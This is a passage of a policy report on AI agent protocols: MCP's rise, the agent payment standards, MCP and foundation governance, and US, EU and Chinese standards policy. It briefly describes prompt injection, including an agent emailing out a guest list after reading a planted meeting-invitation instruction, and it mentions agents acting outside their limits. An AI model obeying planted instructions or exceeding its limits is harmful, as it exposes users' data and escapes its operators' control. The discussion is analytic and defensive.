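But TCP/IP also depended on government money and orders. In the early 1980s, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems such as Unix. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. ARPA acted when the network was small, while the order to buy OSI took effect after TCP/IP had gained many users. In Arthur's model, a push of the same size achieves much less at that later stage.

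Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, recalls the contest between OSI and TCP/IP from the internet side. He calls Russell's history pretty accurate but thinks it pays too much attention to the standards process. He says TCP/IP's head start in users was "really a Big Deal" because people on a bigger network can reach more people.

The two explanations are compatible. The government-funded core of the internet was closed to commercial traffic until 1992, and Russell writes that for much of the 1980s OSI was the only option for businesses that wanted to connect different makers' computers. If the committees had produced usable standards sooner, OSI might have gained its own users. The delay gave TCP/IP time to get ahead, and its lead became too large for OSI to overcome. It is hard to tell from one contest how much the free software contributed.

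TCP/IP's existing users later made it harder for its own designers to change it. The internet community defined a new version of the Internet Protocol, IPv6, in 1996, but in 2013 it carried only about 1% of internet traffic.

### Why did MCP win?

MCP came out in November 2024, and by Stein's count developers had published thousands of tools for it by January 2025. The newsletter Latent Space then published "Why MCP Won", before OpenAI had adopted the protocol. The article reported that posts and a video from a workshop on MCP had drawn almost 300,000 views in a week.

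OpenAI announced its support for MCP on 26 March 2025. It added the protocol to its software kit for building agents first, and promised to add it to its main developer service and ChatGPT's desktop app in the following months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation that December.

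The donation came too late to have caused MCP's early success, because every large competitor already supported the protocol by then. It may have helped MCP keep its position by reassuring those competitors that Anthropic would not change the rules in its own favour. OpenAI's support also came too late to explain the first few thousand tools.

**Timing** explains part of MCP's early lead. IBM's and Google's agent protocols arrived months later, and neither was mainly meant for connecting agents to tools. But OpenAI had launched plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, even earlier, in March 2023, and closed them a year later, so being early was not enough. The better models of late 2024 may have made tools worth connecting.

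Simplicity is a weaker explanation if it means good design. Dash (2025), in *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, called the specification "kinda mid" and credited its openness and how quickly everyone adopted it. The maintainers have since replaced parts of the early design, so it had weaknesses. But a programmer could write a basic server quickly, which probably mattered more to early adopters than how well the protocol would work in a large data centre.

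Free software kits made that possible, as free code had done for TCP/IP. A2A also had free kits, a large company behind it and many announced supporters, yet its agent cards are rare on the public web. Companies may use A2A more in private, but its case suggests that free code and backers do not guarantee wide public use.

One difference is that MCP was useful to a single person from the start. A programmer with Claude's desktop app and one server could let the model read files, whereas someone who adopted A2A needed another agent worth contacting. In terms of Arthur's model, MCP started at 10 and A2A started close to zero, so A2A had to attract many users before it was worth much to any of them.

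**Support from rivals** probably turned MCP from the leading protocol into a standard. OpenAI was the company best placed to launch an alternative, so cautious businesses had reason to wait for one. In March 2025, OpenAI adopted MCP instead, and developers could then expect an MCP server to work with both Claude and ChatGPT. Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts that such a change in expectations will speed up adoption.

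However, OpenAI may have been following developers who had already chosen MCP. Monthly download figures could help separate the two effects. If downloads grew at about the same rate before and after 26 March, OpenAI was mainly adopting a standard that was already winning. A lasting jump in the growth rate would suggest that OpenAI helped MCP win, though some of the jump would be due to other companies that adopted MCP that spring.

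The evidence best fits the explanation that MCP gained an early lead because it was immediately useful and came with free kits, and that support from competitors then persuaded everyone else the lead would last. No government ordered anyone to use MCP, as one did with TCP/IP in 1983.

MCP may also be easier to replace than QWERTY or TCP/IP. Typists had to retrain to switch keyboard layouts, but a coding agent can rewrite a server for a new protocol, and an app can support two protocols at once. Thousands of independent developers would still take time to switch, as the continued use of MCP's old registration method shows.

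### The contest over agent payments

No protocol has yet won in shopping and payments. This area accounted for most of the recent activity in standards for connecting software as of late October 2026, according to Lane (2026) in *Someone Mapped Who Is Standardizing Agentic Commerce*.

An agent that buys something has to place an order, prove that its user allowed the payment, and move the money. 황 (2026), in *에이전트가 결제하는 시대, 승부는 표준에서 갈린다*, a Korean column by the security chief of a digital wallet company, sorts the main protocols by these jobs:

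| Job | Protocol | Who backs it | Direct rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering and checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Universal Commerce Protocol |
| Ordering and checkout | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| Proving permission to pay | AP2 | Google, which passed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group | None among these five |
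| Moving the money | x402 | Coinbase, which gave it to the Linux Foundation | MPP |
| Moving the money | MPP | Stripe and Tempo | x402 |

Protocols that do different jobs can work together. UCP leaves proof of permission to AP2, and AP2 has an extension for x402, in which a server answers a request with a price and the agent resends the request with a payment attached. An agent buying printer paper could therefore fill the basket and check out through UCP, use AP2 to show a signed record of what its user allowed, and pay through x402.

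Google and Stripe each back two of the five protocols, and both are top-level members of the x402 Foundation. As 황 points out, both companies will keep a place in the market whichever protocol becomes the default for each job. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have also joined the foundation, although x402 could take some payments away from cards.

None of the shopping protocols has many users yet. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that just 26 sites had adopted UCP, which is consistent with Breeden's remark in June that people were still making the payments themselves.

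The figures for x402 look much bigger, but the payments are small. When its foundation formally launched on 14 July with 40 members, the project's website showed about 75 million payments in the previous 30 days. They totaled about $24 million, an average of 32 cents each. South Korea's online payment companies handle $24 million in roughly half an hour. Fixed card fees can exceed the value of such small payments, so x402 may be creating a new market for tiny purchases more than replacing cards. Success in that market would not necessarily carry over to ordinary shopping.

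New protocols are still arriving. Visa's TAP proves an agent's identity to a shop. In October, Meta and the customer service company Sierra were leading work on the Personal Agent Protocol, according to クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか* (2026). This protocol covers whether a customer has allowed an agent to act on their account with a business, and how far that permission goes. Decagon launched a rival called PACT on the same day, according to *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) on poppy.md, a site devoted to the Meta and Sierra protocol. The same article predicts that some of the protocols will merge or fade.

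PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for a single winner because there probably won't be one. This is plausible for checkout. A shop can accept orders through two protocols, especially if the company that runs its online store does the technical work, whereas the adopters in Arthur's model must choose one standard and keep it. Supporting both protocols still costs more than supporting one, so shops might drop the weaker one if it stopped bringing in orders.

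The contest between checkout protocols also lacks an event like OpenAI's adoption of MCP. OpenAI and Google back competing protocols, and shops have no strong reason to expect either company to adopt the other's. If one did, expectations could change quickly, and switching would be easy because so few shops have committed to either protocol.

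## Who controls the standards that agents use?

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but two Anthropic employees, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, still have the final say over what the protocol contains. Nobody has to follow their decisions, but most developers do because they build with the project's official kits. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that programmers were downloading the main kits almost half a billion times a month by July 2026.

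### What control of a specification allows

Suppose a calendar company wants proof that a person approved each change to a meeting. MCP has no field for this. If MCP's maintainers added one to the specification and the software development kits, the company could start to require it. Otherwise, the company could define its own field, but few agents would fill it in. The people who control a specification therefore choose which features other companies can rely on, including safety features.

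Whoever controls a standard also sets its defaults. MCP makes authorisation optional, so a developer in a hurry can publish a remote server without it and still comply with the standard.

Control over when a standard changes matters to anyone who has already built on it. When the July release removed sessions without the usual twelve months' notice, companies that relied on them had to rewrite their servers or keep supporting the old version.

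The maintainers' choices also determine who has to do the security work. In the dispute with OX Security, Anthropic left protecting an app's settings to the app's developer. Bucknall and colleagues note that scanning servers' code was likewise postponed until after the first version of MCP's public registry. Without a check in the shared kits or the registry, thousands of developers must each do their own checks, and some won't do them.

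### A weakness inside a government standard

Someone with influence over a standard can also use that influence to weaken security. The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make secret keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2006 as one of four recommended methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US, had promoted it and supplied two of its constants.

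The constants, P and Q, are points on a mathematical curve. There is a rule for adding such points, so a program can multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself that many times. The generator keeps a secret number s and does two things in each round:

1. It calculates s × Q and outputs most of that point's first coordinate.
2. It calculates s × P and uses that point's first coordinate as its next secret number.

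Whoever chose the constants could have picked them so that P = d × Q for some number d that only they knew. Working out d from P and Q alone was infeasible. The output leaves out just 16 bits of the coordinate, so an attacker who knows d can try all 65,536 possibilities to recover s × Q, using a little more output to tell which one is right. Multiplying by d then gives

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P,

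which reveals the generator's next secret number. From then on, the attacker can predict everything the generator produces.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possibility at a cryptography conference in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone knew the secret number d, and NIST kept the method in its standard. The standard allowed developers to generate their own constants, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the method and later dropped it. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made the method the default in one of its software toolkits under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its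 products.

Someone other than the designer can also exploit a weakness like this. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the firewalls' Q with a different one.

Anyone could read the standard, and outsiders found the problem about a year after NIST published it, but they had no power to remove it, and it stayed for another six years. MCP's rules are mostly readable descriptions of messages, where a weakness is harder to hide than in a pair of unexplained constants. MCP's users could still know about a bad default and be unable to change it.

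### Who decides what goes into MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules as of 3 December 2026, the two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, can veto any decision and can appoint and remove core maintainers. There are six core maintainers besides the leads, and the whole group meets every two weeks to vote on proposed changes. The rules describe this arrangement with a programmers' term, "benevolent dictator for life".

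Anyone can contribute to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the project's page on contributors' roles describes how regular contributors can advance. They can become members after two or three months, and maintainers, who each look after one area such as a software development kit, after at least six more. Core maintainers join by invitation. Contributors have no route to the lead role, which the two leads hold for life. If one leaves, the other chooses the successor.

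The same page allows the project to remove someone from a role for breaking its code of conduct or for long inactivity, but it doesn't name anyone who could remove a lead. The core maintainers can start a succession if no lead remains or a lead becomes unable to serve, but they have no stated power to replace a lead whose decisions they dislike. Bucknall and colleagues found that at PyTorch, which also has a lead for life, a large enough majority of core maintainers can remove the lead.

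Only the leads can propose an amendment to the rules. It then needs approval from the Linux Foundation company that holds the project and from two-thirds of the core maintainers. The core maintainers can therefore block an amendment, but the leads can remove those who do.

Seats in MCP's leadership belong to individuals, not companies. The Model Context Protocol proposal that set up this system lists preventing "capture by any single organization" as one reason. If Soria Parra took a job at Google, he would remain a lead maintainer. But Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the eight companies in the AAIF's top tier. The two most recent appointments fit this pattern. In April 2026, Delimarsky became a lead maintainer and Clare Liguori of Amazon's cloud arm joined the core group, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement.

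### Who runs the foundation

The AAIF handles MCP's legal and financial affairs. Its governing board controls the budget and decides which other projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the specification.

Eight companies hold the top, "platinum" level of membership in the Agentic AI Foundation: Amazon's cloud arm AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one board member. The charter caps the level at eight, and the same eight have filled it since the foundation's launch. In an April 2026 copy of the foundation's price list, platinum membership costs $350,000 a year for existing members of the Linux Foundation but is marked "Not Available", so a ninth company could not buy a seat. Gold members pay $200,000 and share one seat. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their size, and have no seat. Universities, charities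 and government bodies can join free as associates but cannot vote.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with two other Linux Foundation funds, the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). The CNCF hosts Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many machines.

| Membership level | Board seats at the AAIF | Board seats at the CNCF | Board seats at the PyTorch Foundation |
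|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One each, for at most eight members | One each | One each |
| Gold | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Two elected developers and the heads of two technical bodies | One for associates and one for the technical council |

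Unlike the other two, the AAIF has a three-year "startup period" during which any platinum member that has donated a project can veto charter changes, an increase in the cap on platinum members, or the admission of another project. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. If the period began with the foundation's launch, it will end in December 2028.

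A separate technical committee reviews new projects. Each platinum member appoints one person to it, and nobody else has a seat. When Bucknall and colleagues checked in October 2026, its chair was one of MCP's lead maintainers and its co-chair was a core maintainer.

David Nalley (2026), who works for AWS and chairs the board, describes the same structure more favourably in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. He points out that the technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch. The foundation also set up seven working groups, on subjects such as security and identity, which members at every level can join. These groups give smaller members a way to be heard, but they make proposals to the board, where platinum members hold nearly all the seats, and to the technical committee, where platinum members hold all of them.

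The foundation grew in October, but its votes did not spread much further. It reached 305 members, adding seven gold, 33 silver and 18 associate members, one of which is NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Under the charter, the new gold members share the existing gold seat and the other 51 have no seat. The foundation also took in four open agent projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Hugging Face and Alibaba are not platinum members, so donating a project does not give them a veto.

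*I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (Lane, 2026) reports that MCP's working group on agents became an interest group on 16 October. Under MCP's rules, working groups draft changes to the protocol, while interest groups discuss problems it should address.

### How the Internet Engineering Task Force chooses its leaders

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which looks after TCP/IP and most other internet protocols, has no members and no membership fee. Anyone can join a working group's discussions. A chair judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus" instead of holding a vote, and sometimes does so by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. The chair must also make sure that the group has dealt with objections. A steering group then gives final approval.

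A nominating committee fills the IETF's senior posts. Each year the IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random from volunteers who have taken part recently, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. No employer can have more than two of the ten. Most of the leaders the committee chooses serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition to remove a leader, the IETF forms a second committee in the same way, and three-quarters of its members can vote the leader out.

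A company can still gain influence by paying engineers to take part full time. Everyone at the IETF formally speaks for themselves, but contributors from a handful of companies have proposed many of its key protocols. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say that the IETF's confrontational style of argument keeps out people from non-profit organisations.

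Employees of big companies are prominent in both the IETF and MCP, so the two differ less in who does the work than in who can remove the leaders. At the IETF, a randomly selected group of participants can refuse to reappoint its leaders, but nobody at MCP has that power over its leaders, Soria Parra and Delimarsky.

### Which other bodies are working on agents

The older standards bodies have started work on agents too. The main ones differ in who takes part:

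| Body | Who takes part | Work related to agents |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Any individual | Ways for websites to verify which bot or agent is visiting them |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Member organisations and invited experts, with community groups open to anyone | A community group on agent protocols, and WebMCP, a draft that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, each with one vote | General AI standards from a joint committee, many of which also apply to agents |
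| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies and universities as paying members | A 2025 recommendation on requirements for agents built on large models and how to evaluate them |

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. The IETF appears to be at an early stage with communication between agents. A recent post listed on its website is titled "Agentic AI communications: Identifying the standards we need".

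Moving a standard to a body such as the IETF or ITU would change its approval process more than it would change which companies write it. Engineers from Google and Microsoft, both platinum members of the AAIF, edit the WebMCP draft. Governments have a formal role at the ITU but none at the IETF.

Standards bodies such as the IETF already influence MCP indirectly, because its maintainers adopt some of their standards. MCP's authorisation rules are based on OAuth, an IETF standard. The rule that a calendar server must refuse an access token issued for another service depends on a separate IETF standard, which Delimarsky added to the specification. The maintainers still decide which standards MCP adopts, and when.

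### The case for a small group

A small group can keep a design simple, which OSI's committees failed to do. The Model Context Protocol's proposal on contributor roles keeps the core group small for this reason, "to ensure coherent technical vision while the project scales".

Centralized control of MCP may allow faster action on security. Bucknall and colleagues, who criticize MCP's governance, accept that its leaders could push through security features from the top. Within eight months, MCP changed its flawed advice on registering clients, although the change did not repair existing servers. The same leaders can also quickly refuse a security change, and nobody can overrule them.

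No study has measured whether MCP's structure leads to faster fixes. A researcher could compare how long MCP, Kubernetes and IETF groups take to publish a fix after a flaw is confirmed. If MCP were no faster, the security argument for concentrated control would be much weaker.

Others value the foundation because it brings competitors together. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, think the AAIF matters more for moving the protocols into a neutral setting early than for its number of members. Nalley credits that setting for MCP Apps, which Anthropic and OpenAI developed together and released in January 2026. But the two companies published their joint proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed, so they could evidently cooperate without it.

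### Can unhappy users leave?

MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and code, change them and publish the result. Programmers call this forking. In principle, the possibility of forking limits what the leads can do, because developers would move to a better-managed copy if the leads made a bad enough decision.

Bucknall and colleagues think a rival standard is probably infeasible now. A copy would start with almost no servers or agents using it, and many of the companies that might support it already belong to the AAIF. This lock-in may still be weaker than TCP/IP's, because coding agents make switching easier.

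Whether a company can realistically leave the protocol also depends on its size. If OpenAI changed the protocol in ChatGPT, many developers would follow because they want ChatGPT's users. If a ten-person company changed it, its tools would stop working with everyone else's agents. The threat of a fork therefore mainly protects the large companies, which already have seats. It doesn't protect people who never chose the protocol, such as the six guests at the budget meeting whose email addresses an agent can read.

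### Is the arrangement legitimate?

Political scientists ask separately whether a decision serves people, whether those people had a say in it, and whether the process was open and accountable. Bucknall and colleagues ask only the last two questions about MCP. They find that anyone can contribute and read the discussions, but that the cap on platinum members limits who has a say and that nobody can hold the leaders to account. They worry that the leaders could, for example, favour their employer's models or block a feature that helps a competitor, but they do not claim that the leaders have done either.

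The more important MCP becomes, the harder it is to justify lifetime control by two employees of one company. A company may run its own product however it likes, and few people would expect a minor programming tool to elect its maintainers. But MCP's backers describe it as becoming critical infrastructure for AI.

Supporters could answer that the arrangement suits a young project and will loosen later. The vetoes do have an end date, but the rules set none for the lead maintainers' terms or the cap on platinum members.

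Some remedies would not slow down daily decisions. A removal clause like PyTorch's would apply only when most core maintainers had lost confidence in a lead. Kubernetes goes further by having its active contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. MCP could elect one or two of its core maintainers in the same way and keep the group small.

Outsiders can also check for favouritism. The rules require maintainers to record their decisions on a shared chat server and expect the leads to explain their reasoning in public. A researcher could use these records to compare the success rates of proposals from Anthropic's employees and similar proposals from competitors. A gap could arise without bias, since Anthropic's staff know the protocol best, but a pattern of vetoes against features that help competitors would be hard to explain except as bias.

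## How do governments use standards to steer AI agents?

No government has a seat on the AAIF's board, and the US standards agency NIST joined as an associate member without a vote. But unlike companies, governments can write a standard into law, refuse to buy from suppliers who ignore it, or order a company to open its product to competitors. So far the US has mostly encouraged companies to write agent standards themselves, while the EU has linked standards to its safety law and used competition law to open Android phones to rival assistants.

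### How a voluntary standard gains force

Suppose a published standard tells companies to keep a record of every approval that a user gives an agent. Nobody has to follow it at first, but several kinds of pressure can make it hard to avoid:

| Source of pressure | Why a company would follow the standard |
|---|---|
| Law | A law requires the standard, or makes life easier for companies that follow it |
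| Public purchasing | Government agencies buy only from suppliers that follow it |
| Contracts | Business partners insist on it, as card networks do with their security standard for shops |
| Insurance | An insurer charges more, or refuses cover, without it |
| Court judgments | A judge may treat it as evidence of what a careful company does |

Governments have already used purchasing to spread a software security standard, the software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it became a de facto requirement for suppliers through a US executive order and later purchasing rules, without any treaty. Once a supplier has produced the list for one government, it can give the same list to its other customers with little extra work.

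Courts work more slowly, through lawsuits. If an agent sends a confidential budget to the wrong people and a customer sues, the court may ask whether the company took reasonable care. A company that ignored a standard its competitors follow would find this harder to show. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but a US appeals court still held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings.

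Legislators can also tie reasonable care directly to a standard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how Colorado's AI law required developers and users of certain systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. As passed in 2024, the law also offered a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation while following a recognised framework, such as NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

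### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it has three pillars:

1. Help industry develop agent standards, and promote US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support open-source agent protocols that their own communities develop and maintain.
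3. Advance research on the security and identity of agents.

The announcement's stated aims are "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and spreading the benefits of agents to Americans and the rest of the world.

Under the first two pillars, companies and programmers write the standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and publishes voluntary guidelines, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST began by inviting comments on agent security and on a paper about agent identity, and planned sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular industries.

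NIST has since published several related documents. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) began a series of posts on agent identity in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued it in October. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from November, sets out common terms for attacks and defences so that later standards can share them. None of these documents is a protocol, but they could influence protocols.

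A common vocabulary can affect what companies report. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives developers ten voluntary practices for agents that act outside their limits, including notifying the government and sharing information with the public. ("Super intelligence" is the term these agencies now use for advanced AI.) The document defines a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. This excludes prompt injection, such as when an agent emails out a guest list because somebody planted an instruction in a meeting invitation. A company that counted only control incidents could therefore report none even if prompt injection succeeded against its agents every week.

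The US may not need much government action to lead. All eight companies with their own seats on the AAIF's board are American. But announcing dominance as a goal could make other governments warier of standards from the US. They already have reason to be wary because NIST standardized a weakened random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties probably wouldn't apply to an agent that only moves budget meetings. They probably would if an employer let the same agent choose which job applicants to interview, even if it used the same calendar server and protocol.

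The Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve. For example, people must be able to oversee it. A harmonised standard supplies the detail, in four steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised European standards body to write the standard.
2. A committee of experts drafts it, and national standards bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
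4. A company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary.

A company may ignore the standard and prove in some other way that it complies with the law. This is expensive and uncertain, particularly for a small company without specialist AI lawyers, so many companies will treat the standard as compulsory.

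In May 2023, the European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have applied.

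| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Further bans, added in 2026 | – | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

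The delay may still be too short. The original plan gave companies about 15 months between the deadline for the standards and the first high-risk duties. To keep that interval with the new date, CEN and CENELEC would have needed to finish by September 2026. In October they published one standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal scholar's criticism of the amendment, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. If the duties had been enforced without standards, each company would have had to guess what counted as enough oversight or testing. But because a committee was late, job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the law's protection.

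No such standard is being prepared for the general-purpose models behind most agents, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the European standards

JTC 21 is the committee responsible for the EU's AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 143 of the committee's members. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

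The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that CEN and CENELEC did not have to publish the drafters' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness on 27 November 2026.

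Defenders of industry's role usually argue that companies have the technical knowledge. An engineer who has watched an agent fail in a customer's accounts knows things that a campaigner or an official may not, and a standard has to be implementable to protect anyone. The number of experts who work for companies is also a poor measure of influence. One well-prepared expert can shape a text more than ten who rarely attend, and national bodies, not individual experts, cast the final votes.

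This is a good reason to include company engineers, but a weak reason to keep the minutes secret, because companies also have an interest in duties that are cheap to meet. If the committee published its drafts and the comments on them, outsiders could check whether requirements became weaker after companies objected, and whether the objections were technical or about cost. Paying civil society experts for their travel and time would address another obstacle the Observatory's report cites, the high fees and cost of taking part.

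Until recently, people could not always read the finished standards for free either. In March 2024 the EU's highest court overturned the Commission's refusal to release some harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). Anyone can read MCP's specification for free, so the company-led standard was more accessible than the ones with legal force.

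### Opening Android to rival assistants

The AI Act is meant to make AI systems safe. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law, can force a large company to give competitors access to its products. One DMA rule requires Google to let other developers use the features of its Android phone system for free and as effectively as Google's own services do.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what this means for AI assistants. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features, many of which had been almost exclusively available to Gemini, Google's own assistant. They fall into four groups:

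- **Starting the assistant**, for example by saying a wake word like "Hey Google".
- **Seeing the context**, such as what is on the screen or what apps have stored on the phone.
- **Acting**, in other apps or on the phone's settings.
- **Using the phone's resources**, including the AI models already installed on it.

A user could then ask a rival assistant to move Thursday's budget meeting in Google Calendar. If the calendar app offers a function for scheduling meetings, the assistant could call it, much as an agent calls an MCP tool. Otherwise, it could open the app in a hidden window and tap through it as a person would, while the user does something else.

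Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027. By 1 August 2028, it must also let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. If Google gives Gemini a new ability within one of the 11 features, it must give competitors that ability at the same time. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decision is legally binding and that Google can challenge it in court, but that this type of proceeding cannot lead to a fine.

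The competition argument for access is strong. About 60% of European mobile users have Android phones. Experiments on agents show that what a model can access often matters more than how it calls a tool, so a better model without access to the user's calendar could lose to a worse one that has it. Users would then choose Gemini because Google owns Android.

Google objects that such deep permissions would let outside apps get around safety protections built into the phone, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). An assistant that reads messages from strangers and can also operate a banking app is an obvious target for prompt injection. Consent protects the user only partly, because someone who agrees once to let an assistant control other apps does not see each action it takes in a hidden window.

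However, Gemini faces the same kind of attack, so the objection doesn't justify reserving these features for Google. Some check on who gets them is still justified, because every additional assistant has its own developers and code, and they bring their own mistakes.

As a compromise, the Commission lets Google require assistants to be certified for five sensitive features, including screen control and access to apps' stored data. To be certified, an assistant must meet published conditions on privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent certifiers will assess applicants and must decide within four weeks. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May.

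Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that this puts Google in charge of admitting its own competitors. Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend an assistant on consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. The five features are the ones a rival assistant needs most, because they let it see and act. The DMA calls companies like Google and Apple gatekeepers, and in an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission wrote that choosing who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper".

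The conditions are also vague. One requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which neither the Commission nor a rejected applicant can easily measure. A numerical test would leave less room for favouritism. For instance, certifiers could test every assistant with the same 1,000 malicious instructions, planted in messages and web pages, and require a rival to follow no more of them than Gemini does. Certifiers would have to keep changing the instructions, because attackers would learn to avoid whatever the test covers, but Google would have to meet the standard it set for others.

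The decision requires Google to provide access but does not create a shared standard. It specifies the results Google must achieve and lets Google choose the technical method, so a developer who builds an assistant for Android may have to write separate code for the iPhone. *Keeping the Gate* adds that the final version dropped several requirements from the April draft that Google provide particular programming interfaces. A general promise of equal access takes much longer to check than a documented interface, which outsiders can test by sending it requests.

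### China's agent standards

China's government has gone further than the US or the EU in publishing national standards for how agents work together, but its GB/Z 185—2026 series is guidance that companies are not obliged to follow. In China's numbering system, "GB" alone marks a compulsory national standard, "GB/T" a recommended one and "GB/Z" a guidance document. Chinese companies may still find it wise to follow the series, especially if they sell to the state.

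China's binding rules on AI are separate from its national guidance on messages. Wasi and colleagues describe a system in which companies must register certain algorithms and go through security assessments if their systems can influence public opinion or social order. An agent could fully follow the guidance and still fail such an assessment.

China has often worked through the International Telecommunication Union, where governments have a formal role. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol. The IETF objected, and the proposal did not become a standard. Like OSI, it had government support but had to compete with a network already in wide use. A Chinese proposal for an agent protocol might do better at the ITU because fewer people depend on existing agent protocols so far, though MCP's lead is growing.

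China has also promised to bring its standards closer to international ones. A 2021 national plan set a target of adopting more than 85% of international standards by 2025. Chinese companies already use protocols that began in the US. Huawei and Tencent have adopted A2A for phone assistants, and Alibaba has donated a project to the AAIF.

### Could agents split into national systems?

Faveri and colleagues, in work funded by Google's charitable arm, distinguish technical interoperability, in which systems can exchange data, from regulatory interoperability, in which countries' rules overlap enough for one product to meet them all. Agents could lose either kind and keep the other.

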